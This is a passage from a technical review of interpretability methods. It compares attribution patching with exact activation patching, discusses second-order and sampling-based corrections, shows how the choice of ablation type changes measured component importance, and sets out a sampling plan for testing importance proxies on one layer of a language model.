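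A proxy can identify the important components despite large errors if their effects are much larger than the rest. Suppose a model has 30,000 edges, of which 29,900 have estimates between −0.01 and 0.01 and the other 100 have true effects between 0.1 and 1. If the estimates for those 100 are wrong by a factor of up to five in either direction, the smallest is still at least 0.02. All 100 edges therefore remain at the top of the list, and the enrichment factor is 300, its maximum. But an edge with a true effect of 0.2 could have an estimate anywhere from 0.04 to 1, so the estimates would not be reliable for ordering the 100 edges or measuring the size of their effects.

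The circuit recovery test also defines importance differently, counting an edge as important if it belongs to a published circuit, whatever its measured effect. Attribution patching can therefore agree well with these circuits but poorly with activation patching. Syed and colleagues note that circuits found by hand are imperfect, which adds noise to the comparison.

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) patched the edges of GPT-2 Small one at a time on six tasks. They used several measures of agreement to compare the results with estimates from ordinary attribution patching and from a version that averages the slope at five inputs between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. In the earlier example, averaging the slope at five evenly spaced points from $t=0$ to $t=0.8$ lowers the estimate from 2 to 1.05, much closer to the true value of 0.86.

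| Agreement with activation patching | Result |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Higher for averaged slopes, and above 0.8 on every task |
| Average error | Large for both; the difference between them is much smaller than the errors |
| Kendall correlation over all edges | Higher for ordinary attribution patching |
| Overlap of the top $n$ edges | Higher for averaged slopes only up to about $n=50$ |

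Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs of edges that two methods put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Most of these pairs consist of two edges that hardly matter, so the coefficient has the same weakness as a Spearman coefficient over a whole layer. Pearson's coefficient depends far more on the few edges with large effects. But doubling all the estimates doesn't change it, so it can exceed 0.8 while the errors remain large. At that correlation, a fitted line would explain at least 64% of the variance, though Hanna and colleagues do not report its slope.

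They also tested each circuit on its own by replacing the signals on all edges outside it with signals from the corrupted prompt. They call the share of the intact model's performance that remained the circuit's faithfulness. Circuits found with averaged slopes were as faithful as those found with ordinary attribution patching, or more so. Ordinary attribution patching failed most on a task about matching verbs to subjects, where its circuits had almost no faithfulness until they contained 1,000 edges. The smaller circuits lacked the edge from the input embeddings to the first feed-forward layer, which is essential for the task. On the task with Mary and John, the smallest attribution-patching circuit that contained at least 90% of the components found by hand had a faithfulness of 0%.

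### Agreement in two robot-control models

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, applied both methods to GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They corrupted the instructions, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, reversing a direction such as "left", or deleting the whole text. They then patched the attention block's output in selected layers of the part of the model that generates movements, using the error in the predicted movement as the metric.

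| Model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5 without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

The *p*-values imply that the correlations for π0.5 use about 63 combinations of layer and corruption. Even if these were independent, the 95% interval for the Pearson correlation would be about −0.16 to 0.33, far below the value for GR00T.

Estimates with the wrong sign explain part of the failure. In four layers of π0.5, attribution patching predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, but the measured effects were between about −0.05 and −0.35, at least 38 times larger in magnitude. Excluding these cases improved the ranking somewhat but barely changed the Pearson correlation.

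For GR00T, the high correlations show that the estimates rank the effects nearly correctly and that the relationship between estimated and measured effects is close to linear. Wulff and Cangelosi conclude that attribution patching also gets the sizes nearly right, but that would require a slope near 1 and an intercept near 0, and they don't report either value. The two models differ in both architecture and training, so the results can't show why one is so much easier to approximate. They do show that a successful check on one model doesn't justify skipping it on another.

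### Adding the second-order term

If curvature causes the errors, one could measure the curvature and correct for it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, do this by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\hat\Delta_2=\nabla_a M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta .$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's activation. It is too large to compute in full for many components, but the formula needs only the product $H\delta$, known as a Hessian-vector product. The procedure for one component is:

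1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the metric, keeping the intermediate steps so that $g$ can itself be differentiated.
2. Multiply $g$ by $\delta$ to get the ordinary estimate.
3. Differentiate $g\cdot\delta$ with respect to the activation, which gives $H\delta$.
4. Multiply $H\delta$ by $\delta$ and add half of the result to the estimate.

The correction must use the whole network's curvature. Zhang and Wang also tried using only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, but the error exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction. Across three models, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it.

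The correction can overshoot when the activation moves a long way. In the example with $1-e^{-2t}$, the second derivative at the start is −4, so the corrected estimate is $2-2=0$, against a true effect of 0.86. A multi-step version divides the path into $K$ equal steps and recomputes the slope and curvature at the start of each. With five steps, the estimate is 0.84. The theoretical bound on the remaining error shrinks as $1/K^2$.

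Zhang and Wang tested the correction on 14 pairs of models and tasks. They calculated the average error on the five components with the largest measured effects, as a share of the range of measured effects. The table shows results for six of the 14 pairs. "Names" is the task with Mary and John, "years" requires a later year than the one in the prompt, and "facts" requires completing a factual statement.

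| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, years | 7.4% | 0.6% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases and more than doubled it in the other, Pythia-410M on names. The method has no fitted parameters, so these are fair tests of prediction. The median reduction was about 26%. The text of the paper reports reductions of 72% to 90% for attention heads, but only one of the 14 cases in its main table shows a reduction that large.

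Curvature can't easily explain the errors that remain on the factual tasks. Taking more steps should bring the estimate closer to the measured effect, but on Pythia-410M, five steps left an error of 64.4%, and integrated gradients, which averages the slope at ten points along the same path, left 63.9%. Since the two methods approximate the path differently but have almost the same error, both are probably close to the exact value for that path. The remaining error would then come from something else, such as a mismatch between the intervention they estimate and the one the researchers measured.

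Better estimates improved some rankings. One attention head in GPT-2 ranks seventh by measured effect but only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. Correcting the estimate moved the head up to 12th, inside the cutoff of 20 heads for the known circuit.

### The reliability score and its cost

Zhang and Wang also use the correction to flag estimates that may be wrong. Their reliability score divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the ordinary estimate:

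$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

A high score means an unreliable estimate, despite the score's name. A score near 1 means the error could be as large as the estimate. The example has a score of exactly 1, and its true error is 57% of the estimate.

On 3,600 components of Pythia-410M, the score had a Spearman correlation of 0.48 with the true relative error. A cutoff of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of those with errors above 50%. Of the flagged components, 36% had errors that large. These figures imply a base rate of about 16% and an enrichment factor of 2.2, where the maximum possible when flagging 40% of the components is 2.5. The score is therefore a useful filter, although most of the components it flags are false positives.

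The researchers propose screening all components by attribution patching, then flagging and correcting only those with high scores. They report that this achieves 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation. The one-step version seems unlikely to save that much, because computing the score already requires $\delta^\top H\delta$, and the correction is half of that number. Flagging makes more sense as a way to decide which components need the multi-step version.

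The larger problem is that the correction needs a separate Hessian-vector product for each component, while attribution patching covers all components with one backward pass. A single product for all components would mix in the interactions between them. An exact measurement requires one forward pass per component and has no approximation error. At 8 billion parameters, the one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task, compared with about 25 GPU-days for integrated gradients. But the researchers also measured the exact effects to calculate the errors, so exact measurement was feasible at that scale too.

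### Measuring a few components exactly

Zhang and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, later developed Guided-AP, which uses exact measurements instead. In a small example on GPT-2, they found that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's error. Measuring those four exactly would remove most of the error, if one knew which they were. They also found that many components' errors on a prompt have the same sign, and that a component's error tends to recur on other prompts of the same kind. Guided-AP uses both patterns.

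For a single prompt, they limited exact measurements to 256 neurons per feed-forward layer, which is less than 2% of the 14,336 neurons in each Gemma-2-9B layer.

1. Estimate every neuron's effect by attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the absolute size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and draw eight at random from each.
3. Measure these 64 neurons exactly and take the median of measured minus estimated effect.
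4. Spend the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Keep the exact values for measured neurons, and add the median error to the estimates for all others.

Adding the same number to all the unmeasured estimates does not change their order. In the regression of measured on estimated effects, it corrects the intercept but not the slope. The reductions of 17% to 26% on Gemma-2-9B mentioned earlier therefore came from more accurate sizes rather than a better order. Compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates, the average error fell by 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and by 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B, both larger models.

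The table compares methods on Gemma-2-9B for 30 groups of prompts from the names task. The error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Exact measurement of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
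| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact measurement of all neurons | 0% | 125.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly. These times depend on the implementation. On another model, exact measurements ran in batches of 16 while the Hessian-vector products ran one at a time, and each product took about as long as 15 measurements. Even so, there is little reason to use the second-order correction where exact measurement is possible.

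Attribution patching was already accurate here, with an error below 2%. A single neuron usually changes a model's output much less than an attention head or a whole layer does, and small changes are closer to linear. The gains from Guided-AP may therefore not carry over to components with large, strongly nonlinear effects. The common shift is also small enough for rounding to affect the results. Recomputing the final step of the measured effects at higher precision, while keeping the original estimates, reduced the improvement on the names task from 17% to 10%. Using the more precise values in the correction as well brought it back to 16%.

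The sample in step 2 must be random. Zhang and colleagues also tried taking the median error of the 256 neurons with the largest estimates and applying it to the rest. This increased the average error in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled it on the names task. A researcher who ablates only the top of a list can't use those results to calibrate predictions for the rest.

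### Learning each component's error from earlier prompts

When many prompts share a task, Guided-AP can learn a separate correction for each component. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on the attention heads in each of two Qwen models, spread over 50 groups of prompts per task. They averaged each head's estimation errors and added that average to the head's mean estimate on 100 new groups of prompts, without taking any measurements on the new groups.

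On factual completion, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% in one model and 79% in the other, although the measurements covered only 13% to 18% of the heads. On subject-verb agreement, there was no clear improvement. On the names task, the correction increased the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical. Adding a correction reduces a head's error only if it has the same sign as that error and is less than twice as large, so a biased correction can easily increase the error.

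Choosing which components to measure is less demanding because it requires predicting the size of an error, but not its sign. A head whose estimate is 0.5 too high on half the prompts and 0.5 too low on the others has an average error of zero, so no constant correction improves its estimates, but it should be a high priority for exact measurement.

Learning across prompts is worthwhile only in long analyses. Where the correction helped, the researchers project that it would take about 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the computing time used by the initial measurements. For shorter analyses, they recommend using that time for more exact measurements.

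### Could the same methods calibrate a weight norm?

The second-order correction requires a gradient and a displacement $\delta$, which both depend on the prompt, so it can't be computed from a weight norm. Anyone who has these can calculate a gradient estimate without the norm. For deleted rows, the ordinary gradient estimate nearly cancels over many tokens, so $\tilde R$ would probably flag almost every row and the curvature term would account for most of the prediction. Cherilyn and Safaai's LP approximates this term from squared slopes, while a Hessian-vector product would compute it directly.

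Guided-AP needs only a number for each component and some exact measurements, so one could try it with norms. Let $n_i$ be the norm of row $i$ after converting it to units of loss with a fitted formula. Since $n_i$ is the same for every prompt, adding the average error from earlier prompts gives

$$n_i+\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}\left(\Delta_{pi}-n_i\right)=\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}\Delta_{pi},$$

where $\Delta_{pi}$ is the measured effect of row $i$ on prompt $p$. The norm cancels out, and what remains is simply the row's average measured effect. Zhang and colleagues tried this kind of average in place of corrected estimates, and its error was 5.8 to 14.9 times as large, perhaps partly because it provides no information about unmeasured heads. Attribution patching contributes a part that changes with the prompt, and a norm has no such part.

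The single-prompt version would do little better. In SmolLM2's layer 7, at least two of the 2,048 rows are catastrophic and most of the others have almost no effect. A random sample of 64 rows would include one of those two only about 6% of the time, so the median correction would mostly move the predictions for ordinary rows towards zero. This would lower the average error, but the prediction for a catastrophic row would still be badly wrong unless that row was measured exactly. Measuring the 200 rows with the largest norms would find both catastrophic rows, but this uses the norm only to choose which rows to measure, which doesn't require a signed score.

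The missing sign hinders prediction less than the missing information about the prompt, because the deletions that matter most usually raise the loss. One could fit a line that predicts the logarithm of the damage from the logarithm of the norm, using rows whose deletion raises the loss, and test it on other rows. The census gives little reason to expect accurate predictions, because the damage varied far more between candidates than their relative norms did. A test within one layer would take a few hundred rows from across the range of norms, hold some back from the fit, and compare the line's errors on those rows with the errors from predicting the same effect for every row.

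## How the type of ablation and the sampling of rows limit the conclusion

The measured effect of ablating a row depends on what the researcher puts in place of the row's output, but fitting a line from norm to damage assumes that each row has one true effect to predict. Any conclusion about a whole layer also depends on which rows the researcher deletes.

### Four ways to remove a component

The later layers of a network always receive some value from a component, so every ablation has to supply one. Zero ablation supplies zero, which is what deleting a row does to its output coordinate. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, since nothing in training makes it a neutral value. Mean ablation supplies the component's average activation over a set of inputs, and resampling supplies its activation on another input chosen at random. Li and Janson (2024),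 in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed a fourth method, optimal ablation, which supplies the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb E_X\,\mathcal L\bigl(M(X;a),\,M(X)\bigr).$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction for input $X$, $M(X;a)$ is the prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal L$ measures how far apart the two are. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust $a$ by gradient descent.

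They argue that a replacement value can do damage in two ways. It deletes the information that the component carried about the input, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a classifier must choose between two equally likely inputs and relies entirely on one component. If the classifier only lost that component's information, it should give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If it instead receives the component's value from the other input, it gives the correct answer a probability of zero, and the loss is infinite.

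Zero, mean, resampling and optimal ablation all choose the replacement without looking at the current input, so all four delete the same information. The average damage over a range of replacement values can't be lower than the damage from the best single value, which is the one optimal ablation uses. Any extra damage from the other three must therefore come from spoofing.

Li and Janson measured the effect of every attention head and feed-forward layer in GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John. They also tried counterfactual ablation, which is activation patching from a matched prompt with different names.

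| Type of ablation | Mean effect | Optimal effect as a share of this one (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampling | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about nine tenths of the effect of zero ablation is spoofing. This share varies between components, so no single factor converts the effects of one type of ablation into those of another. Counterfactual ablation is the clearest example. Its effect on the median component is close to that of optimal ablation, but its mean effect is more than eight times as large, so a few components must account for most of the difference.

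### Why the choice matters most for extreme rows

The second-order expansion shows which components are most sensitive to the choice between zero and the mean. Suppose a row's output $y$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the curvature $h$ is constant, the first-order terms cancel and different tokens do not interact. The expected damage is then

$$\tfrac12h\,(\mu^2+s^2)\ \text{ under zero ablation},\qquad \tfrac12h\,s^2\ \text{ under mean ablation}.$$

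The first is larger by a factor of $1+\mu^2/s^2$. For an output centred on zero, the factor is 1 and the choice makes no difference. For an output that averages 100 and varies by 5, the factor is 401.

Most attention neurons are of the centred kind. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, a workshop paper by Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, replaced the values of randomly chosen attention neurons in four models, comparing zero, mean, resampling and "peak" ablation, which uses the neuron's most common value. With half of the neurons ablated in Mistral-7B, the loss rose by 0.46 nats for peak, 0.54 for the mean and 0.60 for zero. It rose by 2.6 to 4.0 nats for resampling, but the replacements came from random characters, random tokens or generated text, which are stranger inputs than another ordinary passage. In the text encoder RoBERTa, with 90% of the neurons ablated, replacements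 from random tokens gave the lowest loss, so the ranking of methods is not universal. Because the paper ablated random neurons in bulk, its results show how much damage each method does, but not how it would rank individual neurons.

Rows chosen for their extreme activations are the opposite case. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, replaced massive activations in the layer where they first appear. In Llama-2-7B, setting them to zero increased perplexity from 5.13 to 8,977. Setting them to their mean, calculated on different text and separately for first and later tokens, left it at 5.13. In Mistral-7B, zeroing them increased perplexity from 4.99 to 26 million, while using the mean left it at 4.99. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) had already reported this contrast for two Llama 2 models. Whether these activations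 seem indispensable or irrelevant therefore depends on the ablation method.

The same could be true of some rows in the census. Tzanakakis and colleagues only scaled rows down or set them to zero, but one of their experiments on GENERator-EUK-3B suggests what another method would find. Each DNA sequence begins with the same special token. Removing the candidate row's output only at this token raised the loss from 6.385 to 8.722, nearly as much as deleting the whole row. When they removed the output everywhere except at the first token, the loss was 6.386. In a decoder, the output at the first token can't depend on later tokens, so here it is the same for every sequence and equals its mean across sequences. For this reason, Li and Janson leave the first token alone even in zero ablation. Under their convention, ablating this row would raise the loss by about 0.02% instead of 37%.

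The model still needs the value the row writes at the first token, but that value is constant, so the row's importance does not come from information about the particular sequence. In five of the 20 models that Tzanakakis and colleagues rechecked on new inputs, the candidate's extreme activation did not vary with the input and always occurred at the same position. Mean ablation might greatly reduce the candidate's effect in those models too, but in other cases it might not. Restoring the spike in Llama-7B recovered only about a tenth of the rise in loss, and replacing the supernodes of Llama-3.1-8B with their averages was as disastrous as deleting them.

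*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) shows that the type of ablation changed the apparent importance of DINOv3's register tokens but not that of its class token. DINOv3 represents an image with patch tokens, a class token that summarises the image, and four register tokens that provide extra working space. Zeroing the registers lowered classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%, while replacing them with their means, with matched noise or with the registers of another image left it at about 62%. Zeroing the class token reduced accuracy to 0.1%, and so did replacing it with its mean. Zeroing four random patches lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the registers appear far more important than patches only under zero ablation.

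### Which claims survive a change of method

Effect sizes clearly do not stay the same when the type of ablation changes. A calibration fitted to predict the effects of deletions would need refitting for any other type.

Changing the type of ablation partly preserves the ranking of components. In GPT-2 Small, the ranking from counterfactual ablation agrees fairly well with those from mean and resampling ablation, but much less with the one from zero ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found a similar pattern on the same model and task. It ranked attention heads by the effect of ablating each one alone and checked whether the known backup heads came near the top. The area under the ROC curve was 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with the mean.

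Enrichment often persists across types of ablation when the components are attention heads or whole layers. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating five selected heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school mathematics problems by 41% when their outputs were replaced with zero and 36% when they were replaced with the mean, compared with about 6% for five random heads. *Beyond Importance* (2026) reports that the first feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small ranked first of 24 groups of components whether its output was replaced with zero, the mean or a value from another prompt, although the size of the effects depended on the method.

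Even enrichment depends on the ablation method in some settings. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that gradient-based proxies that did well when activations were swapped with those from another prompt did much worse under zero ablation. Tests that keep the selected components and replace everything else are particularly sensitive to the method. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), results for removing the selected components agreed to within seven percentage points across zero, mean and resampling ablation. But keeping only those components preserved the model's prediction in 33% of cases with zero ablation and 3% with resampling.

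Changing the ablation method can also change which rows pass a fixed threshold. If the change shrinks effects to a ninth of their size, a row that raised the loss by 5% now raises it by less than 0.6% and no longer counts as important at a 1% threshold. The base rate changes as well, so the enrichment factor could rise or fall.

Zero ablation is the right choice for pruning, because removing a row sets its output to zero. A researcher who wants to know whether the model uses a row to carry information about the input should also replace the row's output with its mean. Replacing the weights with their mean is a different test. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) tried this with the mean of the whole weight matrix and got almost the same results as with zero, but that mean was tiny compared with the weights it replaced, so the two interventions were nearly the same.

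### What a few random rows can rule out

Even with a suitable type of ablation, the choice of rows limits what the results can show. In SmolLM2's layer of 2,048 rows, r227 and r161 are catastrophic. Five rows drawn at random from the layer would include at least one of them with probability

$$1-\binom{2046}{5}\Big/\binom{2048}{5}\approx0.005,$$

or about 0.5%. In the census the chance was only half as large, because r227 was the candidate and could not also be a control. Harmless controls are therefore what one would expect whether or not the layer contains a second catastrophic row.

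If none of $n$ random rows is catastrophic, the highest rate $p$ of catastrophic rows that remains plausible at the 95% level satisfies $(1-p)^n=0.05$. For large $n$, this gives $p\approx3/n$. Five harmless rows therefore rule out only rates above 45%. If all 110 of the census's random controls were harmless, the limit would be the 2.7% mentioned earlier, or about 56 rows in a layer of this size. This limit assumes that all 22 layers share one rate.

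Random sampling is a poor way to find rows this rare. A researcher would have to delete about 1,590 of the 2,048 rows to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the two. A random sample is much better at measuring what a typical row does, so it complements a proxy that finds unusual ones.

### What each claim requires

Deleting only the $k$ highest-scored rows gives precision but not enrichment or recall, which both need a random sample of the rest as well. If the top $k$ of $N$ rows include $H$ important ones, and $x$ of $m$ rows drawn at random from the others are important, then

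$$\text{recall}\approx\frac{H}{H+(N-k)\,x/m}.$$

When $x$ is zero, the formula gives a recall of 100%, which is far too optimistic. The upper limit on the number of missed rows should then replace the second term in the denominator.

Testing how well the proxy orders rows requires a fair number of rows from across its whole range. With 100 rows, a measured Spearman coefficient of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.33 to 0.64. A random sample would include few rows near the top of the list, and the log-spaced sample of 36 rows included few near the bottom. A researcher can instead divide the list into bands, delete a random sample of rows from each band at a known rate, and weight the results to match. For example, if the researcher deletes a tenth of the rows in a band, each deleted row gets a weight of ten.

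Testing the calibration successfully on held-out rows doesn't show that the conversion works elsewhere, because rows from the same layer share a baseline loss, a test text and that layer's peculiarities. The researcher should therefore also apply the conversion to another model without refitting it.

### Why the largest measured effects are too large

A row's measured effect is its true effect on text in general plus an error that depends on the passages in the test set. When rows are ranked by measured effect, those with positive errors tend to rank higher, so the measured effects of the top-ranked rows tend to be too large.

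Suppose none of the 2,048 rows has any true effect, and the choice of text adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.1% of the loss. The largest measured effect would still be about 0.34% on average. More generally, if true effects and errors both follow normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations $\tau$ and $s$, the expected true effect of a row with measured effect $\hat\Delta$ is

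$$\mathbb E[\Delta\mid\hat\Delta]=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,\hat\Delta .$$

If the true effects and the measurement errors are normally distributed with equal spread, the true effect is on average half the measured one. Real effects are much more skewed, and a rise of 287% is far too large to be an error of this kind. The problem mainly affects rows close to the threshold, where a small error decides whether a row counts as important.

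Measuring the same rows again on the same text doesn't help, because the result will be the same. The remedy is to select rows on one text and report their effects on another. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that researchers seldom report how uncertain their importance scores are, although the scores vary with the sampled inputs. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls for multiple-testing methods in studies that screen thousands of neurons.

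Choosing the best of several proxies, thresholds or values of $k$ inflates an enrichment factor in the same way. The census avoided one form of selection by fixing its candidates before measuring any effects. Tzanakakis and colleagues, however, singled out r749 and r161 for comparison after measuring all 36 rows, so the comparison shows that a proxy can badly misorder two rows, but not how often this happens.

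### A sampling plan for one layer

The following plan tests one proxy on a layer of 2,048 rows. Before deleting anything, the researcher chooses the proxy, sets the threshold at a 1% rise in loss and $k$ at 40, and reserves two separate texts.

| Step | Text | Ablations |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all rows ranked 1 to 40 | First | 40 |
| Delete a random half of the 168 rows ranked 41 to 208 | First | 84 |
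| Delete a random tenth of the 1,840 rows ranked 209 to 2,048 | First | 184 |
| Delete again the 20 rows with the largest measured effects and 40 random others from the sample | Second | 60 |
| Replace the outputs of the same 60 rows with their means | Second | 60 |
| Total | | 428 |

The means come from one extra run on the first text, with separate averages for the first token and for the other tokens. The plan also needs one run of the intact model on each text.

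Suppose the first three steps find six important rows in the top band, two in the middle band and none in the bottom band. The two in the middle band represent four, so the layer has an estimated 10 important rows. Precision at 40 is 15%, recall is 60% and the enrichment factor is about 31.

The bottom band could still contain up to 28 important rows, because a sample of a tenth of the band would miss all 28 about one time in twenty. In that case recall would be only 16%, but the enrichment factor would still be about 8. Uncertainty about the middle band widens both ranges. These 308 deletions are therefore enough to establish enrichment but not good recall. Deleting half of the bottom band without finding an important row would lower the limit from 28 to four, but would require 736 more ablations.

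To assess the ordering, the researcher calculates Spearman's coefficient separately in each band. The researcher uses the 40 random rows from the fourth step to check whether measured effects agree between the two texts. If they don't, noise could explain a low coefficient. For the 20 rows with the largest effects, reporting only the values from the second text avoids inflation from selection. The last step tests how much the sizes and order of the effects depend on using zero as the replacement value.

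Calibration takes more work. The researcher can split the 308 rows at random within each band, fit the conversion on 154 and test it on the other 154. But only eight of the rows in this example are important, so each half would have about four. Collecting 80 important rows at this rate would take ten layers and 3,080 ablations, and testing on a second model would take more.

At one second per ablation, the plan takes about seven minutes, and deleting every row in the layer one at a time takes 34 minutes. For a model this small, deleting every row is better because it gives exact recall on the chosen text. Sampling becomes worthwhile when each run is slow or there are many layers to cover. Llama-7B has 131,072 rows, and deleting each one once would take about 36 hours at the same speed.
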